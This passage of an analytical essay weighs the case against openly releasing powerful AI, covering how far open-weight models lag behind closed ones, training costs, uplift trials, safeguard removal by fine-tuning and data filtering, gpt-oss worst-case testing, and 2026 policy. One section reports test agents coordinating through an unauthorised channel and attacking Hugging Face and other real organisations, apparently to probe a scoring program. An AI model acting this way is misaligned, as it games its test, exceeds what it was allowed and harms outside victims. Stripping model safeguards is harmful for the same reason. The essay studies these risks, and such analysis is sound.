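| General ability | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
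| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The choice of tests probably explains some of the disagreement. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. It also warned that tests can overstate the gap, because researchers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the original. AISI likewise thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried hard to get their best performance.

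Measuring a follower's lag in months can also be misleading. Eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other. If the leaders have just made a large jump, a follower may have reached its level only four months after the first developer did and still be much further behind in ability.

In Bostrom's example, the leader needs six months for its control work. That would use up its whole lead by Epoch's general estimate and leave about two months by CAISI's. But a closed developer's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, so its lead may be smaller than any figure in the table.

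These figures support Hibbard less than they seem to, because the lag exists due to the leading companies keeping their weights private. If they published each model when they finished it, a defector could download it and catch up almost immediately. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their defences, and that time comes from delaying open release.

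### The price of a model and the price of a copy

Hibbard was right that the first system at a new level of ability tends to need enormous computing power. Epoch's rough estimate for training GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little under a tenth as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower on Epoch's index. It also scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4, with little more than a quarter of the computing power.

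If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would take about four million chip-hours and cost $8 million, compared with more than $90 million for GPT-5. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed attempts. Still, many organisations that could not have built GPT-5 could afford to build a similar model half a year later.

Running a trained model costs far less than training one. AISI's longest hacking exercise lets a model read and write up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The $8 million that might train Kimi K2.5 would pay for more than 170,000 attempts with GLM-5.2. Hibbard's barrier is therefore strong if a project publishes only its code, because a defector still has to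 pay for training, but weak if it publishes the trained weights.

An AGI could be much more expensive to run than these models. If one copy needed a thousand chips, it would cost about $17.5 million a year at the same rental price, and the owner of the chips might notice what the AGI was doing. But if the cost fell by two-thirds every year, it would be about $72,000 after five years, and nobody could withdraw the published copy in the meantime. Epoch reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

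Computing power gives careful developers one lasting advantage. A government or large company can run thousands of copies of an AGI for every one that a defector can afford. Whether this is enough depends on the kind of attack. Bostrom gave the example of a future in which it is cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and very expensive to protect against one. Extra copies would help defenders much less against such a microbe than in a search for software flaws.

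### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

Goertzel and Pitt's argument about skill has had one good test in biology, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and AI models of that time, and the rest had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (about 7%).

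This is evidence that written advice does not quickly replace practice in a laboratory. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models tested are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

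In hacking, the shortage of skill is disappearing faster because the model can do the work itself. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's newer model on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. They estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Someone with no hacking knowledge would need to supply only the initial access, the instructions and the money.

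An AGI would be even less like the technologies Goertzel and Pitt had in mind, because it could supply the engineering skill that a terrorist group lacks. Their argument is a reason to worry less about people who have only an unfinished AGI or its theory, but it offers little reassurance once a working AGI is easy to run.

### Whether better AIs restrain worse ones

Careful developers currently have better tools for hacking and for defending against it. In the same test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own commands, while the strongest models gained it on an average of 20. CAISI had similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well below the best closed models.

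But a defender's better AI can't protect a computer until someone installs the fix. In October 2026, Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published in their code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. The defenders had found all of these flaws first, but a weaker AI was able to locate them from the published fixes.

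Firefox's developers could hide their fixes until the update was ready. It's much less clear what a "good guy" AGI would do about a dangerous copy on a stranger's computer. It might help people withstand the copy's attacks, or it might have to shut the copy down. Shutting it down would require someone to give the AGI authority over machines in other countries. Hibbard expected governments to grant that authority but did not explain how they would agree.

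### Measurements that would settle the point

The most direct test of Hibbard's claim would be a contest on simulated networks. Attackers would use the best open-weight model, and defenders would use models that were zero, four, eight or twelve months ahead of it. The test would also vary each side's budget and how long repairs take to install. AISI's existing exercises have no active defenders, so they measure only how well attackers perform. If a four-month lead stopped nearly every attack, the present gap would be reassuring. If attackers still succeeded against defenders who were a year ahead, staying ahead would not be enough.

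To apply Bostrom's argument, developers would have to report how many months of safety work each model needed after it was otherwise ready, and how much that work reduced its performance. Others could then compare the delay with the lag of the nearest rival willing to skip the work, since the lag alone doesn't show whether a leader can be careful and still stay ahead.

Researchers should repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with 2026 models, at least 300 people in each group, and another group using open-weight models without their safeguards. The tasks should again be harmless ones that need the same skills as harmful ones.

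Governments could ask a few companies to hide training runs of different sizes while inspectors look for them through electricity use, chip sales and network traffic. This would show the smallest run that inspectors can reliably find. Governments should repeat the test with finished models, because a defector who has downloaded the weights does not need to train anything.

Takeoff speed is harder to test in advance. Researchers can measure how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and whether the gap between leaders and followers is growing. A steady trend would make Hibbard's gradual path more likely, but a hard takeoff might begin only at a level of capability that no existing system has reached.

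## What open-weight models have shown about the objection

### The email of January 2016

OpenAI's founders privately accepted much of the defector objection within a month of announcing the company. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Elon Musk by email that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* and asked for counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email, and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, answered the same day.

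OpenAI later quoted part of Sutskever's answer in its dispute with Musk, as evidence that Musk had never understood the mission to mean open-sourcing AGI. The quoted part doesn't show what Sutskever was answering, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduced the longer exchange from the records of Musk's lawsuit, which shows that he was answering Alexander. He began by summarising the argument of "the article", which was that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

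Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

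A few weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Sutskever limited that promise in his email but didn't explain how OpenAI would know when to stop sharing. He was also worried about a different kind of person than Alexander was. Sutskever had in mind unscrupulous people with huge computers, and a company that watches only for them will miss Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who is merely careless.

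### What became of the fork

Critics in 2010 imagined a defector downloading source code. In 2026 the valuable download is a model's weights, and retraining them and publishing the result is the closest equivalent to forking the code. The original developer has even less influence over this kind of fork than a software maintainer had, because whoever made it may never need another update.

| What the developer might want to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
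|---|---|---|
| Control modified versions | Customers can adapt the model only as far as the company's service allows | Anyone can retrain the model and publish the result |
| Withdraw the model | The company switches off access | Every existing copy keeps working |
| Notice misuse | The company can check its records and close accounts | The developer learns only what people publish or report |
| Repair a flaw | The company updates the model for all its customers | Each holder decides whether to install a new version |

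Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Some of them work at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the others at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. The description therefore comes partly from a company that publishes its weights, and the table's right-hand column is no longer seriously disputed.

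*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safeguards are also easier to remove from a released model, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Closed models have weak safeguards too. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a closed developer has a chance to notice the failures and close the account. Nobody monitors the attempts people make on a released model running on their own computers.

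Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like the developer's. Most people could not modify a very large model, but a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone able to run it. A safeguard on an open model therefore has to withstand the most capable holder who wants to remove it, even if the developer is mainly worried about amateurs.

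The defector in the early argument could be careless as well as hostile, and open-weight models provide a clear example of carelessness. Further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken them without noticing. The problem was milder with software forks, because a programmer who deletes a safety check can see the deleted line.

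### Safeguards meant to survive copying

If developers could build in a safeguard that nobody could remove, much of the objection would disappear. Researchers have tried to do this with tamper-resistant training, which aims to make removing a safeguard almost as much work as training a new model. So far it has mostly failed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that other researchers consistently undid the existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer. (In each step the model adjusts its weights after seeing a small batch of examples.)

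This is probably because safety training comes last. By then the model has learned the dangerous material, and safety training mostly teaches it not to use that material. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares the result to a thin wrapper around abilities the model still has.

A team from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to keep language models from learning about biological threats by filtering related documents out of their training data. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which made up about 8% of the main training text. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents.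 In another, a small AI model checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training, and the team kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the team made stricter versions. On the hardest version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

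O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless encyclopedia articles, which a careless holder might do, quickly undid one of the leading safeguards added after training, but it did not bring back the filtered models' missing knowledge.

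This is the best answer so far to the claim that a defector can simply delete the safeguards, since there is nothing to delete. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text that the models originally learned from, and a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker little. They suggest that the real obstacle is good data, because experts spent over $200,000 making the public biology dataset and others like it, along with their tests. This is a real barrier for an amateur working alone, but it protects much less once somebody has published either the data or a model trained on it, because others can then use what was published without paying to recreate the data.

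Filtering also doesn't protect against dangerous information that a user supplies. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The team reasonably points out that someone who can find the passage could also read it without a model. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood every combination of attacks. The team had hoped that teaching the models false biology would help, but it didn't.

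For AGI, the more serious limit is what a filter can remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that occur in a small share of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as abusiveness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust. The early critics were mostly afraid of an AGI with bad goals, which resemble a tendency more than a set of facts. An AGI able to do original research could also work out some of what its developers had left out. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out too, because it overlaps so much with the knowledge needed to write and repair software.

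A newer idea is to train a model in separable parts, so a developer can withhold the part containing a dangerous ability and publish the rest. Anthropic, which has worked on this approach with the company AE Studio, calls it promising. Tse and colleagues note that it has worked only at small scale.

### How OpenAI assessed a defector's likely gain

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI could not rely on people to leave the safeguards in place, so it assessed what the larger model could do without them. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether a hostile group could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has High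 capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled group that had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing that group, they made private versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and were as capable as they could make them in biology or hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High, and with the best open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

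Overall, the private versions did worse than o3. They were slightly better than the other open models on some biology tests and about equal on others. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this amount of extra training did not bring gpt-oss to High capability, and the company released gpt-oss but not the private versions.

The procedure starts from the early critics' assumption that someone will remove the safeguards, and tests what that person would gain. This is far more useful than checking how often the released version refuses a request. However, OpenAI designed the test, ran most of it and judged the result, though SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, helped with some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement, the ability that worried the early critics most, because they thought gpt-oss was far from High capability in it.

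They also did not give the rival models the same extra training. This probably understates what a defector could already do with those models, and so overstates how much gpt-oss added. But the tests could understate how much gpt-oss will add later, because they used the best methods of mid-2025 and a defector can apply the methods of 2027 or 2030 to the same weights. If those methods turn out to be much better, OpenAI can't take back the release.

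Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar closed model, even though OpenAI had cut several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss roughly in half and the closed model had learned from all of the data. This is discouraging for filtering, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to filter out nearly everything on the subject. Large datasets repeat much of the same information, so a model can still learn most of it from half the data.

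### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's second question relies on the idea of marginal risk, which defenders of open models often use. Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. If three similar models are already available, a fourth adds little to what a defector can do. Tse and colleagues accept this and would base the precautions for a release on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model well below them would need only light testing, while one that exceeded them would need the most intensive testing available, an outside audit and monitoring after release.

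In the early exchanges, neither side asked what a release would add to what defectors could already do. Critics wrote as if defectors would have nothing unless an AGI were published, and advocates often wrote as if nobody would misuse it. To work out what a release adds, both sides have to describe what a defector could do without it. Few developers measure this properly. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the existing alternatives.

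When developers use the argument repeatedly, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. If each release raises the risk by 5%, the risk nearly doubles after fourteen releases (1.05^14 ≈ 1.98). Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the accumulated change periodically as well as the latest step.

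Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A closed model may be just as capable, but its owner can watch for misuse and cut off access, so an open model of equal ability still gives a defector something the closed one doesn't. The argument also doesn't support publishing the first AGI, because nothing comparable would exist and the marginal risk would be the whole risk.

### What people have done with open models

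The clearest documented harm is AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material online, reported more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them to be criminal. The offenders mostly used openly released image models, which they could run at home without any company seeing what they made. As the objection predicted, the developers never intended this use and could not stop it, and the victims had no say.

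The evidence on terrorism is weaker because it comes from tests. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a commentary on a pilot benchmark that measures how readily models would help terrorists. Open and closed models both did poorly, but open models altered to remove their safeguards had almost none left. The results show that a would-be terrorist could get answers, but they don't show that those answers would be enough to carry out an attack.

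Specialised biology tools may deserve more attention than chatbots. Of the most capable ones, 23% have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues. About one in seven of the leading tools is therefore both fully open and at high risk of misuse. Only 3% of the 375 tools that researchers surveyed had any safeguards. Many biology tools come from academic laboratories, where publishing code is expected.

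People misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, the victims might have discovered the attacks themselves, but probably nobody would have known that an AI carried them out.

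For the same reason, we can't tell from a count of known incidents whether open or closed models cause more harm. Closed developers keep records and sometimes publish what they find, while people usually discover misuse of an open model only when it leaves evidence elsewhere, as the images did. The short list of serious attacks with open models is mildly reassuring, because a catastrophe would be hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence about fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking.

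### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander, who made the objection forcefully in 2015, has become neutral about open weights. In August 2026 he argued in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the closed companies are about six months ahead, which gives them time to warn everyone about a danger before an open model poses it. He also thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, to small ones. If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects a panic and a ban long before civilisation is at risk.

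He applies the same reasoning to biological terrorism. The median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a government that sees two deaths from an AI-assisted attack will act. He concedes that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no attempts while a warning would still be useful.

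More basically, a ban cannot undo a release. Banning open models after the first serious attack would prevent new releases, and perhaps stop respectable companies from using the old ones, but the attacker's model would still work. Alexander's plan is reasonable if the model that causes the first alarm is about as dangerous as open models ever get, but the ban would come too late if a much more dangerous one were already on thousands of computers.

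He would act in advance on the danger from superintelligence, which the first critics of open AGI had in mind, because he expects an AI planning to take over to hide its intentions until it could win. He would wait on the dangers of current models, partly because he thinks a campaign for a ban would fail and use up political goodwill.

Alexander also concedes that open weights are the only way for a person to own an AI outright, and he thinks they might make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs" in a future that depends on AI. This is close to Hibbard's fear in 2008 of a small group ruling everyone else, which Alexander had taken much less seriously in 2015.

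### What defenders and researchers gain

The best-supported benefit of releasing model weights is that it allows some research on how models work and how to make them safer that needs direct access to the weights. Researchers may have to change a model or observe what happens inside it, which closed companies rarely permit. O'Brien and colleagues allowed such research by publishing their *Deep Ignorance* models for others to attack.

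Open models also help people who defend computer networks. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company, and can keep using it during an emergency even if the supplier changes its terms. When Anthropic limited its best system for finding software flaws to selected organisations, everyone else had to defend themselves with the tools they could get, which for many were open models.

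Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the field. The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it is at least as likely that attackers will gain more. In biology, for example, he says a capable model might help someone quickly produce a pandemic virus from easily bought materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Defenders are better placed in software because they can permanently fix a flaw once they find it, although systems remain exposed until their owners install the fix.

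Tse and colleagues try to include this in their rules for release. They ask how many people could misuse a model, under what conditions and with what abilities, and compare the answer with a society's capacity to withstand the harm. A model could therefore be unacceptable to release one year and acceptable the next, once most companies have repaired their software. This approach is sensible, but the weights reach every country on the same day, including the least prepared.

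### When closed laboratories lost control of their own agents

The defector objection depends on the assumption that a closed laboratory can at least control its own system. Events in the summer of 2026 weakened that assumption.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published these figures in August after an independent investigation. It thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

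Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had configured badly, some as far back as April. A malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

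The companies that describe themselves as the most careful were running these models, and outsiders suffered the damage. Nobody had stolen the models or removed their safeguards in order to cause harm. A laboratory in a hurry can be a bit of both Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, whom Alexander's essay treated as separate people. Hibbard's question about how anyone would know that Dr. Good was really good also has more force now, because the victims depended on the companies to work out what had happened and admit it.

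The incidents don't show that publishing the weights would have helped. The faults were in the tests and the barriers around them, which an inspector inside the company might have seen but someone who downloaded the model would not. OpenAI could also contain its agents once it knew what they had done, and in August it paused part of its training for two weeks. With a released model, thousands of people might run similar tests behind weaker barriers, and no single organisation could stop them all. The incidents are strong evidence for outside supervision of closed laboratories but rather weak evidence for open release.

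Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That fairly summarizes what has happened, since the notable cases of 2026 occurred inside closed companies. But the early critics were worried about a system that nobody has yet released, and a framework meant for the most capable open models will eventually have to address such a system.

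### Where developers and governments stood in late 2026

American companies had to take sides over open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American systems through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

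On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading closed laboratories shared concerns about open weights. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned that rules made in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argued for giving defenders comparable models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models. The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

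The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also hoped that a broad community would find weaknesses and develop safeguards, which is Linus's law applied to models. Closed laboratories have a commercial interest in the dispute because they gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals, as does Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone who runs their own model.

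Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. The tests would have to apply worldwide to be effective, and he thought even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons.

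Such a rule would partly answer the defector objection, since it would stop a dangerous open model before anyone had a copy. But it would have to work much better for open models than for closed ones, because a company can still withdraw a closed model if a test misses something. The tests would therefore have to include measuring the model after someone has tried hard to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

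Z.AI has already tried something between open and closed release. In August 2026, citing the risk of misuse, it let selected security organisations examine GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions. It then gave wider access through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but it did not make the model harmless. In October, Epoch's researchers used the model to turn published Firefox patches into working attacks.

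Tse and colleagues would make this kind of caution routine. They propose fully releasing models whose risks remain acceptable even after tampering, restricting or phasing the release of models with higher but tolerable risks, and suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in fields such as biology or hacking. Their restricted options include downloads for approved users only, which Meta tried in February 2023 with its first LLaMA model. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan. If each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand users will leak it. Supervised access on the developer's own computers avoids this problem.

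Governments have mostly placed duties on developers. Under the European Union's rules, the provider of an open model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks also becomes its provider and takes on duties. China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and specify prohibited uses. In July, a United Nations scientific panel called for common thresholds for unacceptable risk.

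These rules give companies and hosting sites good reasons to be careful, but an anonymous person who alters a downloaded model is unlikely to report an incident to EU regulators. Tse and colleagues say nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model after release and uses it to cause harm.
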